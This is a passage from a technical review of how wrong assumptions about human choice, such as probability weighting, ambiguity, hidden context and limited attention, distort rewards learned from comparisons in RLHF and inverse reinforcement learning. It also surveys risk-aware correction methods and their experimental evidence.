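If half the comparisons involve a 1% risk and half a 50% risk, the inferred cost is 90 minutes, the same as with no 1% comparisons. Even if 99 in every 100 comparisons involve a 1% risk, it rises only to about 117 minutes. Changing the cost moves the predicted log-odds fifty times as much at a 50% risk as at a 1% risk, so the few comparisons with large risks dominate the fit. With mixed data, a developer can at least detect the error by checking the predictions separately at each probability, because they will fail at 1%.

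Unknown odds have a similar effect. Suppose a maxmin rater thinks the risk is between 1% and 5%. They choose as if it were 5%, so a program that uses the midpoint, 3%, overstates the penalty they assign to a collision by two thirds. If raters later learn that the risk is 3%, the inferred penalty falls, even though their view of collisions hasn't changed.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

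Every choice model is wrong to some degree, so we need to know which errors matter. Most of the theory on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's actions instead of their comparisons. RLHF also assumes a model of how choices depend on reward. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to this work, says RLHF assumes that labels reflect the underlying reward apart from some Boltzmann noise. For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley-Terry rule.

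Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person with true reward R* who behaves according to some rule g, and a learner who assumes a different rule f. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The wrong assumption is harmless if R′ always has the same optimal policies as R* or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under f.

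How much error a learner can tolerate depends on what it assumes.

- If it assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless.
- If it assumes Boltzmann noise, it finds the right optimal policies whenever the person's most frequent actions in each situation are exactly the optimal ones, whatever the rest of their behaviour looks like. (The person must take every action at least occasionally.)
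- By the stricter standard, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise can be wrong only about the amount of noise. This rescales the rewards without changing the order of policies.

Errors about the environment are more serious. The learner has to know the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome) and the discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards). If it has either one wrong, it may learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

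Even a small error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that however small the error, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, and two rewards that far apart have little in common.

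For example, suppose a learner believes that a route has a 1% risk of collision. A reward of −9,900 for colliding and +100 for arriving safely averages zero, and so does a reward of 0 for both outcomes, so the learner cannot use choices of route to distinguish between them. But if the true risk is 1.1%, the first reward averages −10. Multiplying both of its values by a thousand keeps the average at zero for a 1% risk but lowers it to −10,000 for a 1.1% risk.

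The collision example fits this theory because probability weighting here amounts to an error about transition probabilities. A person who gives a 1% risk a weight of 7.9% chooses exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who believes the risk is 7.9%. The inferred cost was wrong by a predictable factor because the example fixed the reward for safe arrival at zero, leaving only the cost of a collision to learn. With that restriction, a learner that assumed a 1% risk when the true risk was 1.1% would overstate the cost by only 10%. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards in this sort of way can remove the worst cases, provided the true reward is still allowed.

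Probability weighting is exactly equivalent to holding false beliefs only for simple risks. With several possible outcomes, each outcome's weight depends on its rank, so changing the rewards can change the beliefs needed to imitate the person. If each amount of money has a fixed utility, the common ratio reversal is impossible under expected utility with Bradley-Terry errors, so the definition of harmless error excludes this case from the start. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that none of the standard models covers the kind of risk aversion people show, and they leave prospect theory to future work. The theorems therefore give reason to distrust a reward fitted to such choices, but they do not show how wrong it will be.

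They are also worst-case results. One of them states that arbitrarily small changes in a person's behaviour can lead to a completely different reward under any continuous choice model, which includes Boltzmann noise. As the long version of the work points out, the proof uses rewards that are close to zero everywhere, and few people whose preferences are worth learning have rewards like that. (A variant in the shorter paper holds even if all the rewards have the same overall size.)

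Fixing the choice model might not be enough either. In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually a single number for each step that depends only on what happens in that step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that such rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive objectives. Even with an exact model of how a person weighs risks, there may be no reward of this form for which maximizing the average total produces the policies the person wants.

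### Hidden context

The theorem about Boltzmann noise concerns people who choose among all the available actions at once. It suggests that a learner will find the best answer as long as people choose it most often, but this may not hold for the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF. Those comparisons can conflict in ways that no set of scores can match, and then the fitted scores may be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair.

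One common source of disagreement is what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

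Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the Bradley-Terry score for including it is lower than the score for omitting it by ln 4, or about 1.39. For the company, including the information is a gamble because the effect depends on which kind of user reads it. The fitted scores rank this gamble below omitting the information despite its positive average, as a risk-averse person might, although no user faced any risk.

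The Borda count explains the pattern. When raters see all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons they win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's share equals its average percentile over users, where each user's percentile is the answer's position among that user's utilities for all the answers. A student who desperately needs the grant can't move an answer above the hundredth percentile, so strong feelings count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

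Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their average utility if hidden context adds random variation to each answer independently, drawn from the same distribution, and that distribution has no unusual shape. But in general, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. When they trained on both halves without marking which label was which, the text explained a smaller share of the variation in scores (0.53) than it did for the helpfulness labels alone (0.89) or the harmlessness labels alone (0.77). The method can therefore detect that something is missing, but a low share could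 result from mixed instructions, careless raters or real differences in taste.

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that learned a distribution of scores for each answer did worse when it ranked answers by their average score, at 31% or 32% depending on the version. Ranking them by a score near the bottom of each distribution cut the rate to 20% or 13%, because it penalized answers whose labels disagreed. This caused little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

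### Limited attention

Raters can also fail to notice what matters. Xing (2026) observes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a 50–50 split can mean either that the answers are equally good or that one contains a serious error few raters have time to find. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers nearly equal scores.

Xing writes the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

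log-odds = η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that a careful rater would see, β is how much attention the pair receives, and η is a tendency to choose one side regardless, such as the longer answer. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the fitted scores are simply a rescaled version of the true ones. Trouble starts when some differences are easier to see than others.

Suppose careful raters would assign rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to answers A, B and C. C is badly written, and its faults are obvious next to B. A's advantages are subtle. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted model ranks B first. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average, and A wins only 60%. The Borda count therefore gives the same result as it does with hidden context.

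These rates also violate Bradley-Terry's requirement that the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. Here, the log-odds of A over B (0.4), B over C (2.0) and C over A (−0.4) add up to 2.0, so no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the sizes of the majorities. The majority preferences still don't form a Condorcet cycle, because A beats both other answers.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total variation. Random error alone would produce some inconsistency, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. This share averaged 2.5% in the simulated sets, and only 0.8% of the sets had a share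 as high as the real votes did.

This is good evidence against Bradley-Terry for these votes, but the effect is small. The best scores lose about 0.003 bits per vote, and part of that is sampling noise. No single loop stands out, so the result doesn't identify any group of models whose majority preferences go in a circle. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06), and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

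The votes also do not show that attention is responsible. They combine many people and prompts, and averaging alone can produce the same inconsistency, because an average of several logistic curves is generally not logistic. Xing acknowledges this and also proves that labels alone are not enough to separate reward from attention and default tendencies, because for any rewards, some values of η fit the data perfectly.

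Measurements other than the choice itself, such as response time, can help. In an earlier experiment that Xing re-analysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of that difference, but response times were informative. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But judging angles is much simpler than judging an essay, and a fast choice between two essays might mean only that the rater didn't read them.

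### Telling the causes apart

Comparisons of finished answers can't violate the independence axiom, however inconsistent they are, so neither the Chatbot Arena votes nor the mixed Anthropic labels are evidence about it. Testing the axiom requires raters to compare prospects with stated odds, and the navigation example suggests how.

An experimenter would show each rater the direct route and the detour many times, with collision risks of 1%, 10% and 50% and detours of many lengths. For each risk, the switching point is the detour length at which the rater chooses the detour half the time. Each explanation makes a different prediction about the switching points and about how sharply choices change around them.

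| Explanation | One rater's switching points | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with random errors | In the ratio 1 : 10 : 50 | |
| Probability weighting, η = 0.61 | In the ratio 7.9 : 19 : 45 | The ratio persists when raters take more care |
| Raters who differ in how much they mind collisions | In the ratio 1 : 10 : 50 for each rater | The ratio changes when the data are pooled |
| Limited attention without default tendencies | In the ratio 1 : 10 : 50 | Choices change less sharply where attention is low |

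Rater identifiers are essential because of the third row. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility, but 80% of raters consider a collision as bad as a 50-minute delay and 20% consider it as bad as a 300-minute delay. With the same amount of noise as before, half the group accepts a detour of 0.97 minutes to avoid a 1% risk of collision and 26 minutes to avoid a 50% risk. The pooled data imply that a collision is as bad as a 97-minute delay in the first case and a 52-minute delay in the second. Someone who saw only the pooled data might conclude that people overweight small risks. The effect is much weaker than under Prelec's curve, which makes the two estimates differ almost ninefold, but it could be larger in a more divided group.

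Testing for inattention requires a second manipulation. In Xing's model, a distracted rater chooses more randomly but has the same switching point, unless a default tendency shifts it. Swapping the positions of the two routes would cancel a habit of choosing the one on the left, and removing the word "safe" would reduce a habit of choosing the option with that label. A rater might also skim the odds and treat 1% as just "small", which would move the switching points in the same way as probability weighting. Giving some raters more time, or paying them to be careful, would help distinguish inattention from probability weighting. If their switching points move towards 1 : 10 : 50, inattention was at least part of the cause.

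The Zurich experiment described earlier used much of this design with money lotteries. It found the common ratio effect in individuals' preferences, so differences between people can't explain the effect there. To run the same check on a preference dataset, a developer would need to keep each rater's identity, instructions and response times with the labels, and include some comparisons that differ only in their stated odds.

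## Corrections that model attitudes to risk and ambiguity

If raters compare options whose odds they know, a developer can estimate the raters' attitude to risk along with the reward. The main correction keeps the Bradley-Terry model but replaces each option's average score with its value under cumulative prospect theory. A second approach infers which probabilities a person acts on. Both depend on how the developer models inconsistent choices. Some other methods use ideas from prospect theory only to change what the AI system learns to maximise, so they do not estimate anyone's attitude to risk.

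### Fitting the reward and the attitude together

The learner starts with a guess for the reward and a guess for the rater's attitude, then processes each comparison as follows.

1. List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities.
2. Score each outcome as x = θ · φ(o) − r. Here φ(o) is a list of measurable features, such as the number of collisions, θ gives the weight of each feature, and r is the reference point.
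3. Sort the outcomes by score and combine them into one value V, using the value function and decision weights of cumulative prospect theory.
4. Predict the choice with P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · [V(A) − V(B)]), where k measures how consistently the rater chooses.
5. Calculate the usual loss for that prediction.

The learner then adjusts θ and the attitude parameters together to reduce the average loss, and repeats the process. If the decision weights equal the probabilities and the value function is a straight line, the model reduces to the standard one.

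In the earlier navigation example, a person considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay but treats a 1% chance of one as if it were 7.9%. Suppose they can avoid that risk with a 5-minute detour, and k is 0.5. The direct route has a value of −7.9 and the detour −5, so the person takes the detour 81% of the time. An expected-utility learner with the correct collision penalty assigns the direct route a value of −1 and predicts the detour only 12% of the time. It can fit the choices only by raising the penalty, but a learner with a weighting curve can adjust the curve instead.

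Choices at a 1% risk alone can't tell the learner which adjustment to make, since a 790-minute penalty with no weighting fits them equally well. A second risk level can. This person's switching points, 7.9 minutes at a 1% risk and 45 minutes at a 50% risk, have a ratio of 5.7, which is right for Prelec's curve only if η is about 0.61. That curve gives a 50% risk a weight of 45%, so the penalty must be 45/0.45, or 100 minutes. (The next section covers how many comparisons this kind of separation takes.)

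### A test with simulated raters

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* tests the method on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated 50 runs of each action in each scene and treated the results as the action's possible outcomes. Five features describe each run: the distance kept from pedestrians, how far the robot made them deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions.

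The raters were also simulated, and there were three kinds. The first maximised expected utility. The second followed prospect theory with the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. The third had a stronger attitude to risk, with a loss aversion of 3 instead of 2.25 and a more curved weighting function. An expected-utility learner and a prospect-theory learner each received comparisons from every kind of rater, in five repetitions with different random seeds.

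The expected-utility learner had lower regret with expected-utility raters, probably because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made it less efficient with limited data. With both kinds of prospect-theory rater, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

No humans took part, and the prospect-theory raters followed the same equations that the prospect-theory learner fitted, so the result shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true.

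Regret here is the difference in value between the action the rater would choose and the action the learner selects in a new scene, so it does not measure error in the reward weights. In the navigation example, a learner with the 790-minute collision penalty would have zero regret at a 1% risk, even though its penalty is almost eight times too large. The paper suggests that the prospect-theory learner can separate what raters value from how they treat risk. A direct test of this would compare the fitted weights with the true ones, which the researchers had set themselves.

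Two details of the simulation would matter more with real people. First, the simulated raters use Prelec's weighting function, but with parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 for their own function. A 1% chance of a loss therefore gets a weight of 5.7% instead of 4.0%, so these raters exaggerate small risks more than the 1992 estimates imply. Second, each of the 50 runs counts as a 2% chance. If an action has a 1% risk of a collision, about 61% of 50-run samples contain no collision, and the rest put the risk at 2% or more. This does no harm in the simulation, because the rater and the learner use the same sample. But if a person reacted to the true 1% risk, the model would be fitted as if they had reacted to a risk of zero or at least 2%, and the mismatch would distort the estimate of their attitude to risk.

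### Human choices with known rewards

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared two models on human choices. The "noisily rational" model applies the Bradley-Terry rule to expected rewards, and the "risk-aware" model applies it to prospect-theory values. The researchers set the rewards themselves, so they had to estimate only people's attitudes to risk and the noise in their choices.

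In the first experiment, 30 people imagined driving to return a rental car when a traffic light turned yellow. Stopping meant a late fee, and accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Stopping had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 95%, and accelerating did when it was 5%. Most people stopped in both cases. The noisily rational and risk-aware models fitted these choices equally well at 95%, but the risk-aware model fitted much better at 5%. The noisily rational model never gives the option with the lower expected reward more than a 50% chance, so 50% is its closest prediction when most people choose that option.

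In the second experiment, people chose which tower of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and again only the risk-aware model could predict this.

These results are good evidence against risk neutrality but little evidence against expected utility. Someone with the utility function x^0.9 maximises expected utility and prefers the stable tower, since 20^0.9 is 14.8 and 0.2 × 105^0.9 is 13.2. Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts the opposite choice because it overweights the 20% chance of success, giving the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The risk-aware model can match the participants' choices only with different parameter values.

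The comparison also favours the risk-aware model because it is more flexible, with six parameters to the noisily rational model's one. Kwon and colleagues measured how closely each model reproduced the same distribution of choices it was fitted to. Both models learned from the same amount of data, but they acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce. The very small p-values may also be misleading. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 parameter samples drawn by the fitting algorithm, not the number of people. If the test was run on those samples, it shows that the algorithm reliably finds a better fit, but not how much the result would vary with other participants.

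Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, so a robot that predicted the unstable one often reached for the cup they wanted. They finished faster with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance, though the difference in distance is borderline (t(9) = 2.24). Correct predictions helped, but any model that predicted the stable tower would have had the same advantage.

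A robot may not know beforehand how sensitive its partner is to risk. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, use cumulative prospect theory to let an agent adapt to its partner without this knowledge.

### Inferring the probabilities a person acts on

Prospect theory describes how people distort stated odds. When the odds are unknown, another approach is to infer a set of probability distributions from a person's actions. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that a person follows maxmin expected utility with costs in place of utilities, judging each action by its highest average cost under any distribution in such a set, 𝒬. Their method is therefore the correction closest to a model of ambiguity aversion. The person minimises average cost if 𝒬 contains only the true distribution,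 and considers only each action's worst outcome if 𝒬 contains every distribution.

A rule of this form is called a coherent risk measure, and it always meets four conditions.

- If one action never costs more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding the same amount to every possible cost adds that amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two uncertain costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

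Any rule that meets all four conditions can be written as a worst-case average over some set of distributions. The conditions exclude some attitudes that people actually have, such as preferring unknown odds to known ones when a prize is unlikely.

A coherent risk measure can also describe people who know the odds. Suppose someone values a lottery at 90% of the average of its worst three quarters plus 10% of its overall average. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,960, so they take the sure 3,000. But a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 80 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 75, so they switch to the riskier option in the second question. This is the common ratio effect without any ambiguity. Singh and colleagues count covering both risk and ambiguity in one framework as an advantage, but it also means that a wide set 𝒬 doesn't show which of the two a person dislikes.

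#### How observed actions narrow the set

When the costs are known, the algorithm starts with every possible distribution and assumes each observed action was the person's best option. It works out the highest worst-case cost the action could have had, then removes every distribution under which the action would cost more. For example, someone who considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay and takes the direct route to save 5 minutes can't be acting on a set that includes collision probabilities above 5%.

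This kind of choice reveals only the highest collision probability in the set. To find the lowest, we would need a choice in which a collision leads to the better payoff, such as whether to buy a bet that pays out if one occurs. A person whose set runs from 1% to 5% would value that bet as if the probability were 1%. Ellsberg's experiments switch the winning colour for the same reason.

In a simulation with three possible disturbances, the inferred set came close to the true one after about 20 observed decisions. Singh and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited observations, the algorithm predicts the person's actions exactly. The proof assumes that the costs are known and have a convenient mathematical form, and that the person never makes a mistake.

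If the costs are also unknown, each action depends on products of probabilities and cost weights. The algorithm first narrows down the possible products, then separates them into probabilities and cost weights, though in general only approximately. People also plan several steps ahead and make errors, so for the driving experiment Singh and colleagues used a different version, which estimates the set and the cost weights by maximum likelihood. As in the Bradley-Terry model, costlier actions are exponentially less likely.

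#### The driving experiment

Ten people drove a simulated car and tried to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car kept going as before, accelerated or braked (30% chance each), or changed lanes (10% chance). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They practised for a minute, then drove for one minute to provide data for training the models and another to provide data for testing them.

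The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral model for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% smaller. The largest improvement was for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind. In the set inferred for this person, the chance of braking ranged from about 50% to 85%. For participant 4, who followed at about three car lengths, the set showed no clear bias or spread, and the two models predicted the distance about equally well.

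Because the test used a separate minute of driving, extra parameters alone wouldn't have made the risk-sensitive model predict better. But the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which the participants had never seen. Participant 2's whole range of braking probabilities lies above the true 30%, so a single mistaken belief that the lead car braked 60% of the time might explain much of the improvement. A fairer test of ambiguity aversion would fit the risk-neutral model with one distribution for each driver and check whether a set of distributions still predicted better.

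The experiment shows that the assumed attitude can change the inferred reward for a real person. For participant 5, the risk-neutral model gave a weight of 0.19 to the penalty for getting too close and 0.23 to the penalty for falling behind. In the risk-sensitive model, these weights were 0.07 and 0.64. Nobody knows the participant's true weights, so we can't say which model was closer, but a system trained on the first set would put much more weight on keeping its distance than one trained on the second.

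#### Choosing more informative situations

Many observed actions rule out only distributions that the algorithm has already removed. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that a robot is often the source of the uncertainty people face, so it can choose manoeuvres that are likely to reveal something new. They report that this makes the inferred set of distributions converge faster and with less variation.

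Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, design questions that a robot financial adviser could use to learn a client's cost function and attitude to risk. They start with a finite list of candidate pairs, each with one cost function and one attitude to risk. The client chooses between options whose probabilities are set by the method, which gradually gives more weight to the candidates that best explain the answers. In simulations, well-designed questions found the right candidate much faster than random ones. The theory requires the true pair to be on the list, which is a strong assumption for a real client.

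### Where the noise enters

The prospect-theory learner above adds random error to the value of each option. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that this can distort estimates of risk aversion. Beyond a certain point, increasing a person's assumed risk aversion can make the model predict that they will gamble more often.

For example, suppose people choose between a sure 49 and a coin flip that pays 100 or 4. Their utility for an amount x is x^a, so a lower a means more risk aversion. The second column shows the sure amount that each person considers as good as the coin flip. The third column uses Bradley-Terry noise with k = 1.

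| a | Sure amount as good as the coin flip | Chance of gambling, with noise in the option's value | Chance of gambling, with noise in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 52 | 95% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 43 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 47% | 2% |

The person in the last row dislikes the gamble most, but according to the third column they take it almost half the time. This happens because all the utilities move closer together as a falls. The sure amount's utility exceeds the gamble's expected utility by 1 at a = 0.5, but by only 0.11 at a = 0.1. With the same amount of noise, the smaller difference makes the choice look almost random.

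This could badly mislead a learner that fits the attitude and the reward together. If someone takes the coin flip 27% of the time, an a of 0.5 and an a of about 0.81 both explain it. A person with the lower a would swap the gamble for a sure 36, while a person with the higher a would want more than 46.

Apesteguia and Ballester fix this by putting the noise in the risk attitude itself. In the last column of the table, each person's *a* fluctuates around the value in the first column, following a logistic distribution with a scale of 0.2. The person gambles whenever *a* rises above about 0.895, where the two options are equally good. A more risk-averse person's *a* is above that point less often, so the chance of gambling falls steadily as risk aversion increases. This resembles the model that Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer, in which the utilities of outcomes fluctuate.

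In 2011 the economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed another remedy, which keeps the noise in the option's value but rescales the utilities for each pair so that the best outcome in the pair scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The sure amount's lead over the coin flip then grows from 0.125 to 0.25 as a falls from 0.5 to 0.1, as it should. With one scale for all pairs, where 0 always scores 0 and 100 always scores 1, the lead still shrinks, from 0.10 to 0.07.

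People prefer a sure 4,000 to a sure 3,000 whatever their risk attitude, so a model with noise only in the attitude gives the opposite choice a probability of zero. If that choice appears even once in the data, the model can't fit them. Allowing a small chance of a random choice solves this for money but works less well for a reward model. Comparisons of finished answers involve no risk, yet raters are often inconsistent about them, and more so when the answers are close in quality. A reward model therefore needs a second source of noise for those comparisons. If that noise is also added to the values of uncertain options, the original problem can return.

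#### Estimating utility and error together

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, instead assume that the person maximises expected utility, and estimate how much error would explain the choices that don't fit. In their model, the log-odds of choosing one lottery over another equal the difference in expected utility divided by an unknown noise scale s. They cite evidence that people faced with the same risky choice again choose the same option about 75–85% of the time, so some allowance for error is necessary.

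Chen and Liu allow the utility function to have any shape as long as it rises with money, never becomes steeper, and stays below a maximum slope, rather than assuming a formula such as x^a. The learner estimates the function only at the amounts that appear in the lotteries and joins these points with straight lines. This makes the fit a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver can find the global optimum. They prove bounds on the estimation error and test the method on a simulated person.

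The assumption that utility never becomes steeper represents risk aversion, and the method can go badly wrong if that assumption is false. Suppose someone always prefers a coin flip for 100 or nothing to a sure 50. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 has utility 1, the assumption requires the sure 50 to have a utility of at least 0.5, so no permitted function favours the coin flip. A result of Chen and Liu implies that the best fit then makes the noise infinite and predicts a 50% chance of either choice, as if this perfectly consistent person were answering at random.

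Dropping the assumption of risk aversion would fix this case, but not the common ratio reversal, which no utility function can produce with errors of this kind. An estimate of the noise is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because a high value may mean that the person is careless or that the model excludes their actual preferences.

### Methods that change only the training objective

The corrections above change the model of the person whose choices supply the data. Other methods draw on the same theories but change only what the policy is trained to maximise.

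Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. It calculates a score for each answer,

r = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which is positive if the model has become more likely to give that answer since training began. It then compares this score with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. A good answer has the value λ_D · σ(β(r − z)), and a bad one has the value λ_U · σ(β(z − r)). Training raises these values.

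The logistic curve σ is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, much like prospect theory's value function. With β = 1, a small change in an answer's score has about 14 times as much effect at the reference point as four points away. The weights λ_D and λ_U can make bad answers count more than good ones, which plays the role of loss aversion.

However, KTO leaves out probability weighting, and the people who supply the labels never choose between gambles. Developers set λ_D, λ_U and β, so the method doesn't estimate anyone's attitude to risk. Its "gains" are changes in how likely the model is to produce an answer, which a person reading the answer doesn't see or experience.

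Policy gradients for prospect-theory values use the whole theory, including the probability weighting. Prashanth and colleagues, whose paper described the two weighting functions, replace a policy's average reward with its value under cumulative prospect theory. The algorithm runs the policy many times, sorts the runs by total reward and weights each one by its rank. If one run in ten ends in a collision, Prelec's curve with η = 0.61 gives collisions a weight of 19% instead of 10%. Because a run's weight depends on its rank, the algorithm can't score each run separately and average the scores. Instead, it shifts all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, estimates how the value changes, and moves them in the direction that improves it.

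This method takes both the reward and the weighting curve as given. Combining it with a reward from a standard model can count the same attitude to risk twice. In the navigation example, the 790-minute collision penalty already reflects the person's probability weighting. If a policy then weights the 1% risk at 7.9%, it will take a detour of up to 62 minutes to avoid that risk, while the person would accept a detour of less than 8 minutes.

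*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* makes a similar change to Nash learning with risk-averse preference games, which give extra weight to the cases in which the policy does badly. Suppose one policy wins 90% of comparisons on half the prompts and 20% on the other half, while another wins 52% on every prompt. The first has the higher average, 55%, but a player who considers only each policy's worse half of the prompts prefers the second. This caution may protect against a policy that fails on some prompts, but if a developer chooses how cautious the player is, that setting doesn't measure how cautious the raters are.

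## What comparisons can identify, and how many are needed

A reward model with a weighting curve or a set of beliefs has more unknowns for the comparisons to determine. Sometimes the comparisons can't determine them, because two people with different utilities would answer every question in the data the same way. In other cases the answers would differ, but finding the difference would take more questions than any developer could ask.

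### Separating utility from weighting

In the navigation example, two risk levels were enough to separate the collision penalty from the probability weighting, because Prelec's curve has only one free parameter. The estimates also become precise after relatively few comparisons. With 100 comparisons at a 1% risk and 100 at a 50% risk, the 95% interval for η runs from about 0.59 to 0.63, and the interval for the collision penalty runs from about 98 to 102 minutes. These intervals assume the same noise as before and detours close to the person's switching points.

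Most of this precision comes from assuming Prelec's formula. Without it, each new risk level adds an unknown weight. Comparing a certain collision with a certain delay gives the penalty directly, and the switching point at any other risk level then gives the weight of that risk.

This still assumes that a 20-minute delay is exactly twice as bad as a 10-minute one. If the shape of the utility function is also unknown, even comparisons at every probability may not be enough.

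Suppose Ana maximises expected utility, with utility √x for an amount x. Ben values money at its face amount but squares every probability, so he gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth p · √x to Ana and p² · x to Ben. Ben's value is always the square of Ana's, so they rank all such gambles in the same order. For example, both value a 50% chance of 100 the same as a sure 25. Ana satisfies the independence axiom and Ben doesn't, but their answers to common ratio questions can't show this difference, because every gamble in those questions has a single prize.

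We can distinguish Ana from Ben with a gamble that has two prizes. A coin flip for 100 or 36 has an expected utility of 8 for Ana, which makes it as good as a sure 64. Ben follows rank-dependent utility and gives the 100 a weight of 25% and the 36 a weight of 75%, so the flip is worth 52 to him. If they can choose between the flip and a sure 58, Ana chooses the flip and Ben takes the 58.

Questions with two prizes can even recover the utility function before we know any of the weights. Ask for the amount x₁ that makes a coin flip for x₁ or 4 as good as a coin flip for 100 or 16. Then replace the 100 with x₁ and ask the same question again to get x₂. If w is the weight of the better prize, the answers imply that

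w · [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − w) · [u(16) − u(4)] = w · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The step from 100 to x₁ is therefore worth as much as the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever w is. Ana answers 144 and then 196, and her steps grow because she has diminishing marginal utility. Ben answers 136 and then 172, in equal steps of 36. With more such steps we can trace out the whole utility function, and then use the price of a single-prize gamble to find the weight. A price of 25 for a 50% chance of 100 means a weight of 5/10 for Ana and 25/100 for Ben.

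Researchers often have only certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people find as good as each gamble. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) uses data from 75 people, whose choices between gambles and sure amounts established their certainty equivalents. Because a certainty equivalent reflects both utility and probability weighting, the analysis first converts it into a weight using prospect theory's utility function. The weight depends on the exponent assumed for that function. If someone finds a sure 25 as good as a 50% chance of 100, the weight is 0.25 with an exponent of 1, 0.30 with 0.88 and 0.50 with 0.5.

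Asking people for prices may also create the pattern the researcher is trying to measure. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) presents a model in which people's valuations show the usual inverted-S weighting even though their direct choices don't. The model predicts that the pattern can reverse if the researcher asks for a different quantity, such as the probability that makes a gamble as good as a given sure amount. A reward model has to predict choices, so it is probably safer to find x₁ and x₂ through a series of choices than to ask people to name them.

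Preferences are harder to identify from pooled data. According to *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), which considers lotteries over three prizes, the share of people choosing each lottery reveals the mix of preferences in a population if everyone maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, different mixes can generally produce the same shares. This is another reason to keep rater identifiers with the labels.

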